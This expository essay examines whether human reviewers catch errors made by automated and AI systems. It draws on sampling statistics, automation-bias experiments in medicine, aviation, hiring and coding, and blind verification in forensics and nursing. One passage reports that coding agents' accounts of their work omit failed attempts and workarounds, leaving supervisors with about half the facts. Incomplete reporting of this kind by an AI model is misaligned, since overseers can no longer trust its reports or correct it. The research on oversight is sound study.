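Suppose the lender can spare about 160 hours of staff time. Employees could review all 10,000 decisions for one minute each, which takes 167 hours, or independently reproduce 300 randomly chosen cases at 30 minutes each, which takes 150 hours.

If the colleagues find no errors in the 300 random cases, the lender can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n random cases without an error. A system with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n cases. When p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is just under 5%, and it is lower still for higher error rates. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples of more than 30 and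 urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero.

The system in the example, which gets 5% of its decisions wrong, would almost certainly fail this test. The sample would contain about 15 errors, so the lender could estimate that the error rate is between 3% and 8%. Correcting those errors would still leave about 485 wrong decisions in place.

Reviewing every case can correct far more errors. If someone settles the disagreements, the lender fixes 450 errors when the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the machine's, and 123 when ρ is 0.5. But the review does not show how many errors remain, because a log of 123 confirmed corrections looks the same whether the machine made 130 errors or 500. To find out, the lender would have to reproduce a random sample of the cases its reviewers approved.

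Finding no errors in 300 cases is still compatible with nearly 100 wrong decisions among the 10,000. If only 60 of the sampled applicants are self-employed, the upper limit on the error rate for self-employed applicants is 5%. A clean sample also cannot rule out a mistake in the written lending policy. Very low error rates are impractical to demonstrate, since an upper limit of one in a million takes three million clean cases. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the related argument that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment could show that separately written versions fail independently.

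### The same argument in factories

Manufacturers have faced this choice since at least the 1920s, when engineers at the Bell telephone system worked out a theory of acceptance sampling. An inspector tests a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise, inspectors check the whole batch. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military tested only samples of its bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

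*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives the sampling plans that require the least inspection on average for a given level of protection. Suppose a factory makes batches of 1,000 pieces, normally with 0.45% defective, and a buyer will run a 10% risk of accepting a batch with 3% defective. The best plan is to test 170 pieces and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. This requires inspecting an average of 205 pieces per batch, including full inspection of batches that fail. Testing 75 pieces and allowing no defects gives the same protection but raises the average to 340, because 29% of normal batches fail. A lender that requires a sample with no errors has the same problem, because a system with an error rate of only 0.5% would show at least one error in 300 cases 78% of the time.

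Dodge and Romig acknowledged that a buyer who inspects only a sample cannot be sure about each piece, and they did not recommend sampling for vital characteristics when it is feasible to inspect every piece. In their calculations, they also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. That is a fair approximation for someone with a gauge, or perhaps for a colleague who spends half an hour with the documents, but not for an employee who has one minute per case.

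The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that manufacturers relied too much on inspection of any kind. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, quotes him as saying that the quality, "good or bad, is already in the product" by the time an inspector sees it. Deming wanted managers to improve the process instead. The lender could do this by taking salaries directly from payroll records, so that nobody can type £2,400 for £4,200. But Deming allowed exceptions. According to Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, one was calculations and other paperwork in a bank, where Deming considered mistakes "inevitable but intolerable".

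Deming derived a rule for when to inspect that weighs the cost of inspecting an item against the expected loss from letting it through. The answer is always to inspect everything or nothing. In 1985, Papadakis applied the rule to several factory cases and found some in which full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. For the lender, reproducing all 10,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or ten hours for each of the 500 errors. That is worthwhile if the loss from a wrong decision exceeds the cost of ten hours' work. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would take 500 hours per error. The lender therefore needs a sample to learn its error rate before it can apply the rule. The rule also assumes a stable process, so one sample at the start is not enough.

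The people who redo the work need checking too. Deming (1972), in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions*, showed how much an inspector's habits can distort a result. He used a correlation that measures how closely a single inspector's results resemble each other, which is different from ρ. If this correlation is only 0.04 and each inspector handles 51 items, the variance of the overall result triples. By the same arithmetic, 300 cases split among six colleagues would give the lender roughly as much information as 100 independent ones, and a clean sample would support a limit of about 3% instead of 1%.

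Deming's remedy was to have several inspectors test some of the same items independently. He and Morris Hansen described a survey of buried gas pipe in which four inspectors judged the pipe's condition at 640 points. At about one point in 20, all four inspected the pipe independently, and the supervisor could stop the job and retrain them if their results diverged. The final results showed no significant difference between inspectors, which Hansen and Deming attributed to the supervisor's constant study of those shared points.

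## Experiments on whether reviewers notice machine errors

The error rate of the lender's checker was an assumption. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often real people miss a machine's errors, usually by planting errors in its advice and counting how many the user misses.

### Cockpits and mammograms

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students who used it knew that it could fail and that the gauges never failed.

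Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted every one. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

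Researchers distinguish omission errors from commission errors. A loan employee makes an omission error by not looking for a problem that the software did not flag, and a commission error by following the software's wrong recommendation to refuse an applicant.

The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it. But a student who followed the aid every time would have scored 88. Compared with that score, the aided students gained between five and six points by catching the aid's errors and lost about five by mishandling events that it had announced correctly.

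Professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which pilots received a false engine-fire alert. The experimenters had reminded them that a real fire would show on five other indicators. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

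In 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

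If the lender's employees did no better than those very experienced radiologists, they would miss about 270 of its 500 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if their errors were independent of the machine's. The comparison is rough because reviewing loans differs from reading mammograms, and because the radiologists never rated the same images without a suggestion. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate even without one.

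### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

A deployer might expect reviewers who miss individual errors to still notice if the whole system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The paper describes all of them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system.

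The researchers told all participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the fourth. For the last ten, they also showed each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have given 50%. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they must have accepted 42% of them. In the first block, they were less accurate than the system they were supervising. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than people working without it.

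After the test, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were still neutral about a system that had just been wrong ten times in a row.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before answering. The other half had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Designers call requiring an answer first cognitive forcing. It is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. It showed no sign of helping here. In the last block, the people who answered first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first, though with 24 people in each group and wide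 variation within both, chance could account for much of that gap.

The first answers of the group that judged first also measure unaided accuracy, which did not fall significantly across the four blocks. In the last block, the AI disagreed with every correct first answer and agreed with every wrong one. Anyone who switched to its answer had therefore formed a correct view and dropped it for a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine, since their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

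Other evidence supports anchoring more clearly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before making their own judgment became noticeably more likely to defer to it, especially when a language model's explanation came first. The heart-sound system gave only one word, "normal" or "abnormal". Order may matter more with an explanation, because it gives the reader reasoning to adopt as well as an answer. Researchers have also tested judging first in other settings, with better results in some.

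The decline in this experiment was also much faster than in most real failures. With only ten recordings at each level, participants could not easily have distinguished a system that was right six times from one that was right five times. Their performance in the last block is harder to excuse, because a participant who relied on their own ear would have disagreed with most of the recommendations. The researchers cannot tell whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched traces lowered accuracy more in that block.

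### Faulty advice from a language model

Language models give reasons for their advice, which could help a reviewer spot an error or make the error more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

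Doctors offered chatbot recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over six cases, only three of which had faulty recommendations. If the errors affected only those three cases, the difference on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the difference would be larger among doctors who read the recommendations.

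Part of the difference, however, may come from good advice helping the other group. Every group in this trial used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether doctors did worse with faulty recommendations than they would have with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

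Fluent writing may make reviewers less likely to notice machine errors. In a person, a confident and well-organised explanation usually means that the writer knows the subject, and readers may carry that expectation over to a machine that writes well about everything. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. To test it, researchers would have to give people the same wrong diagnosis in polished and clumsy versions. There is more evidence for a second explanation, that errors are missed because the output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites work showing that people defer more to an output when it is harder to corroborate independently. Long, fluent documents are often hard to corroborate, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

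People can still be tempted to trust a tool's output without checking it when the tool requires their approval. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, asked 63 people to spend about 15 minutes with a tool that drafts literature reviews and requires the user's approval at several stages. Afterwards, 35% gave high ratings when asked how much they trusted its summaries without further checking. The researchers surveyed attitudes and did not measure whether participants overlooked errors.

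### Overseers who were warned about bias

The experiments described so far left people to find the errors themselves, but one by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned them about the fault. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed timed addition tasks or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

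Some of the professionals chose without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning made no detectable difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI in only 55% of cases, when coin tosses would have agreed with it about half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had.

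Even this slight influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. For oversight, it matters more that participants did not distinguish good advice from bad. They often overrode the generic AI, but their decisions still reflected its bias. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

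Aversion is not universal. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview after seeing neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. Their decisions tended to mirror the bias. How far people follow a biased system evidently depends on the task and on how the advice appears on screen, so neither experiment gives a general rate.

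### Errors that leave no trace in the output

A diligent reviewer can still miss an error that the output does not show. The lender's faulty mortgage rule is one example, and software has many others, because a program can run smoothly and still be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

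Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

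Few of the misses were due to laziness. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, though in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases the participant's checking produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those the participant looked at it and did not recognise what it meant. Participants who succeeded spent an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who did not, although some of that time presumably went on the repair.

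Supervisors of coding agents often read only the agent's account of its work, not the code, so even a very attentive supervisor cannot question a workaround that the account leaves out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, compared such accounts with complete records of the work on 37 coding tasks. They asked questions about the state of each task, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. Readers with the complete record recovered 92.7% of the answers, compared with 52.0% for readers with only the agent's reports. The most common problem was that a report mentioned something without enough detail to be useful.

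Noticing an error may also not be enough to get it fixed. In *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), an agent wrote code to build a three-dimensional scene with a house, trees and cars, and a human evaluator commented on it after looking only at the finished picture. In three sets of ten attempts, each with more detailed instructions than the last, the agent never produced a scene that met all four requirements.

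In the clearest example, the agent's code treated the ground as an obstacle, so every position for a tree counted as a collision and the program ran out of time before placing anything. The evaluator reported that trees were missing. The agent rearranged its code, which made the trees appear but let them overlap the house. When the evaluator reported the overlap, the agent reintroduced the original fault. The evaluator was right both times, but several faults could have produced each picture, so the agent could not tell from the comments which one to repair.

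Wang and Wang then added one instruction about the code, to leave the ground out of the collision checks, and the agent succeeded in all three new trials. This fits their view that the problem was the evaluator's lack of information rather than the agent's lack of skill. But the new trials could run for three rounds, while the earlier sets had stopped after two, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. The study also used only one evaluator, so it is a case study of how feedback can fail and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

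### Rare errors are easier to miss

Researchers plant errors generously, because a study with one error in a thousand cases would need an enormous number of cases. The lender's system was wrong 5% of the time, which is less often than the machine in any of these experiments:

| Experiment | How often the machine failed | Failures that got past people |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12% of events | 41% of missing alerts, 65% of wrong instructions |
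| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of images, after ten correct suggestions | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 10% of recordings at first, 100% at the end | 42% in the last block |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Four tasks in six, two of them silently | 61% of silent defects |

The tasks differ too much to rank them by the last column. The middle column matters because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

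Breast screening shows a similar pattern. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms in which cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. Without AI, they caught a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, and raised markedly more false alarms. The difference in how common cancer was may not be the only reason. The settings also differed in other ways; for instance, the radiologists in the study did not see earlier images of the same women.

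These studies concern rare targets, which differ from AI errors, but there are signs that people also pay less attention to machine errors after the machine has succeeded. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua predicted that people would make less effort as their AI became more accurate, perhaps so much less that a better AI would lead to worse decisions. In his field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, those with the better AI judged applications less accurately.

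More accurate AI can still leave fewer errors after review, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose the lender's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and its employees, who now see fewer errors, go from missing half of them to missing three-quarters. Of every 10,000 decisions, 75 errors now survive instead of 250, so applicants are better off. But the reviewers now catch only 25 errors instead of 250 for the same hours of work, so a lender that justified the review by its old results would overestimate how much protection it now provides.

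### When people and AI do better together

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis pooling the results of many experiments that had measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse. People were better at identifying birds in photographs, for example, while the AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews. A likely reason for the difference in results is that someone who knows birds can tell which of the AI's answers to reject, whereas someone who is poor at spotting fake reviews is also poor at judging which verdicts are wrong. Gains were also larger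 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks that involved a decision, perhaps because people and AI can each do part of the work.

Several of the experiments above fit this pattern. The hiring and lending professionals would have earned more by following the AI's recommendations, and those who had its help earned no more than colleagues who worked without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement when doctors received patient information in stages.

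Skitka's students did slightly better than either the aid or people working without it, but they also had gauges that were always right, which most reviewers lack. The payslip would serve the same purpose for the loan employee. Without it, the employee can improve on the software only by being a better judge.

Reviewers may also shift errors from one kind to another without reducing the total. With AI support, radiologists in the breast-screening study caught a 7% smaller share of cancers, correctly cleared a 28% larger share of healthy women and spent 38% less time reading. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many avoided false alarms would justify one missed cancer, which accuracy figures cannot determine.

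Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of successful oversight. The first is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is whether they do at least as well as the person alone. Their participants failed the first test when the system was working well and the second when it was malfunctioning. A deployer should apply the first test if it wants review to improve everyday performance, and the second if it wants a safety net for malfunctions. The second test requires knowing how staff perform without the system.

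### How far the results apply at work

Whether experience protects reviewers is unclear. It reduced the effect in the mammography study without removing it, and made no difference in the heart-sound trial. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries, and the AI sometimes flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while the figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and the AI's errors were false alarms, which a specialist can dismiss by looking at the spot the AI marked.

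When an AI misses a finding, it gives the reader no spot to look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. Specialists who are good at rejecting false alarms may therefore be much worse at catching what the AI misses, so a study of one skill cannot substitute for a study of the other.

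In some respects, laboratory conditions probably make reviewers look more careless than they are. A doctor who hears a suspicious murmur can examine the patient, order a scan or ask a colleague, but the participants in the heart-sound trial could do none of these. Real mistakes also have consequences, and one participant in the coding experiment admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

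Other experimental conditions make reviewers look more careful than they would be in ordinary work. Participants know they are being watched, and the programmers wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked. Participants can also guess that the researchers have planted errors. After the programmers saw their results for the first three tasks, the proportion of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. A loan employee seldom learns which of last month's approvals were wrong and has no reason to expect a trap.

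Nobody has shown that these influences cancel out. The experiments show that trained people can miss most of a machine's errors while feeling confident, which is enough to reject the assumption that a reviewer will catch them. They do not give a miss rate that a lender could use in its own calculations. Most lasted an hour or two, while an employee who approves recommendations for a living has months to learn how the system tends to behave or to stop checking its output.

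## Experiments on procedures that make the reviewer more independent

Most reviewers in these experiments saw the machine's answer before they formed their own, and few had anything reliable to compare it with. Organisations can change both conditions. Forensic laboratories, hospitals and screening programmes have tried hiding the first answer from the second checker, asking checkers to commit to an answer before seeing the first one, and planting known errors to test whether checkers are paying attention. Some of these procedures bring review close to independent reproduction, but they cost much more than having a reviewer sign off on the machine's answer.

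### The Mayfield fingerprint

After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators. An FBI examiner ran it through a database of prints from tens of millions of people and matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. He spent 14 days in custody before the Spanish police identified the real source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud.

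At the time, FBI examiners could choose their own verifier, who knew the conclusion and who had reached it. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the first examiner charted 15 points of similarity between the two prints. Ten were real features that happened to resemble Mayfield's. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger, and none was among the seven features the examiner had marked before he saw Mayfield's prints. The Inspector General concluded that he had read details from Mayfield's clear print into the blurred one.

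It is less clear whether the verification procedure was also to blame. An international panel of fingerprint experts thought that knowing the first conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations, and the unit chief admitted that it had biased his own. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the procedure caused the error. The verifier waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, which suggests that he took care, although he left no notes and declined an interview. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, later made the same mistake without any pressure to agree with FBI colleagues.

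The inquiry gave weight to Moses's error, but that error shows only that an examiner could make the mistake without workplace pressure. By his own account, he reached a point where "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he too knew the answer he was checking. The Spanish police worked separately and told the FBI in April that their result was negative. The FBI's laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" without finding out why the two results differed. An independent examination had therefore exposed the error weeks before the arrest, but it made no difference because the laboratory did not treat the disagreement as a reason to start again.

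Since taking the job in 2001, the unit chief had also never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier in thousands of identifications. That record, like an override rate of zero, is hard to interpret.

### What a blind examiner would catch

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. The FBI and the research company Noblis later ran a large accuracy study that gives some idea of how much this could help. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The non-matching pairs came from difficult database searches like the one that produced Mayfield's name.

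The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons, and no two examiners made the same one. They missed true matches far more often. In 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger, they wrongly concluded that the prints came from different people.

The examiners in the study did not verify each other's work, so the researchers estimated the effect of blind verification by comparing the answers that different examiners had given to the same pair. Most other examiners had disagreed with each of the six false matches, so a blind verifier would probably have caught them. Individual examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of matching pairs, with pairs whose prints were too poor to compare included in the total. Two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair in an estimated 0.85% of cases, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent. A blind second examiner would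 therefore catch about five in six wrongful exclusions, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.11 in the formula for shared errors.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reported nearly the same result with a newer and larger database. Its 156 examiners again never repeated one another's false matches, and they repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. However, one participant made most of the false matches, and the six errors in the earlier study are few to generalise from. The participants also knew it was a test. Neither study rules out another case like Mayfield, in which an unusually close resemblance misled four experienced examiners.

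Neither study compared blind verification with ordinary verification. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one study in firearms examination that had. In that study, the odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when that examiner did not know the first conclusion, and the effect was stronger when the first examiner was the more senior. But the study used real cases whose true answers nobody knew, so some of the additional disagreements may have been mistakes by the second examiner. Examiners do not always repeat even their own conclusions. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated 89.1% of their identifications.

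Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. It does give that impression, but one study in which the correct answers were unknown cannot show that such checks catch no errors. Scurich and Albright also say that the field needs more research on both blind and non-blind verification.

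They also describe a 2023 proficiency test in which about 19% of examiners' answers wrongly matched bullets to a gun that had not fired them. A blind verifier would have faced the same hard comparison, so one picked at random from the same examiners would have repeated the false match on those bullets about one time in five and called the comparison inconclusive about half the time. These are rough estimates because the bullets varied between test kits.

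The FBI laboratory adopted blind verification for a narrow set of cases, mainly those that depended on a single print, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). A supervisor gave an unmarked photograph to an examiner from another team. Exclusions and inconclusive results went through the same process so the second examiner could not assume a match, and examiners said they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion. An internal review had also proposed mixing in decoy prints, but staff who tried to make them found it slow and difficult. Other identifications still went to a verifier who knew the first examiner's conclusion, although that verifier now had to examine the print again from the start and document the work.

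### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an independent double-check as one in which one nurse prepares the dose and the other compares it with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking the second to agree.

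In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for only 36 (1.0%), so an audit of signatures would have shown excellent compliance even though very few checks were independent.

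Where policy required double-checking, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between the checks and fewer errors. The comparison is imprecise because nurses skipped or failed to complete the check for only 231 doses. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. This may be because nurses check more carefully when the check is their choice, or because they choose to check when they are already being careful. The study included only 36 cases of independent checking, too few to test its effect.

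Staff had reasons for falling back on primed checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's units, found that these checks let staff satisfy a rule requiring two signatures when they were short of people and time. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse asked why a dose that had not changed in three shifts needed the whole procedure again. An employee who approves similar loan recommendations all day could raise the same objection to reviewing each one in full.

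*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulated medicine rounds with planted errors. Each pair of nurses used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order.

| Nurses | Errors caught when checking alone | Errors caught with an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
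| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The fall among the less experienced nurses could be due to chance, but they clearly did not gain. If two nurses had each independently caught 66.3% of errors, together they would have caught about 89%. Part of the shortfall presumably came from errors that were hard for everybody. Another part came from social loafing, in which people try less hard because someone else shares the task. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Hiding the first checker's answer from the second does not prevent this loafing, because the first checker still knows that a second check will follow.

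The independent check added about five minutes for each set of medicines. The primed checks on the real wards averaged 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, so a hospital could already be spending this much time on second checks that aren't independent. The researchers who ran the trial doubt that independent double-checking suits every medicine and suggest helping nurses check better on their own.

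### Answering before the machine does

An organisation can also ask one reviewer to answer before seeing the machine's output. This avoids paying for a second person and, unlike an ordinary approval, leaves a record of what the reviewer thought unaided. The FBI introduced a similar rule after the Mayfield case. Examiners must finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print, and they use a separate photograph to record anything they notice afterwards. This lets a supervisor see which details an examiner found only after looking at the suspect's print.

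Requiring reviewers to answer first addresses the backwards reasoning in the Mayfield case, but it has had mixed results in experiments with AI advice. It showed no benefit in the heart-sound trial. It did better in a 2021 experiment on nutrition choices by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who tested it alongside other ways of making people think before they accepted advice. Participants in these conditions accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received ordinary explanations, but they rated the most effective designs lowest.

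In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. A lender that adopted the procedure would need a rule for cases where the reviewer's answer differs from the AI's, such as sending them to someone who opens the payslip.

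An evidence-synthesis project in Glasgow goes further in separating the two. In evidence synthesis, researchers appraise published studies and combine their findings. In this project, a person and an AI system appraise the studies separately, and their appraisals are compared only afterwards. Disagreements then show where to look again, whereas someone who starts from a finished AI appraisal may never notice that they would have judged a study differently. But the person has to do the whole appraisal, so the AI saves no labour on that step, and the comparison doesn't reveal a flaw that both overlook.

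### Breast screening with one radiologist fewer

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. This is expensive, and radiologists are scarce. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* puts the UK's shortfall at 29%. Programmes have therefore tested whether AI can do one of the two readings, a rare case of a machine replacing an established independent check.

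The largest randomised test is Sweden's MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI. Its final results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Most women in the AI group therefore did not get a second, independent human reading, and their one radiologist could see what the software had marked.

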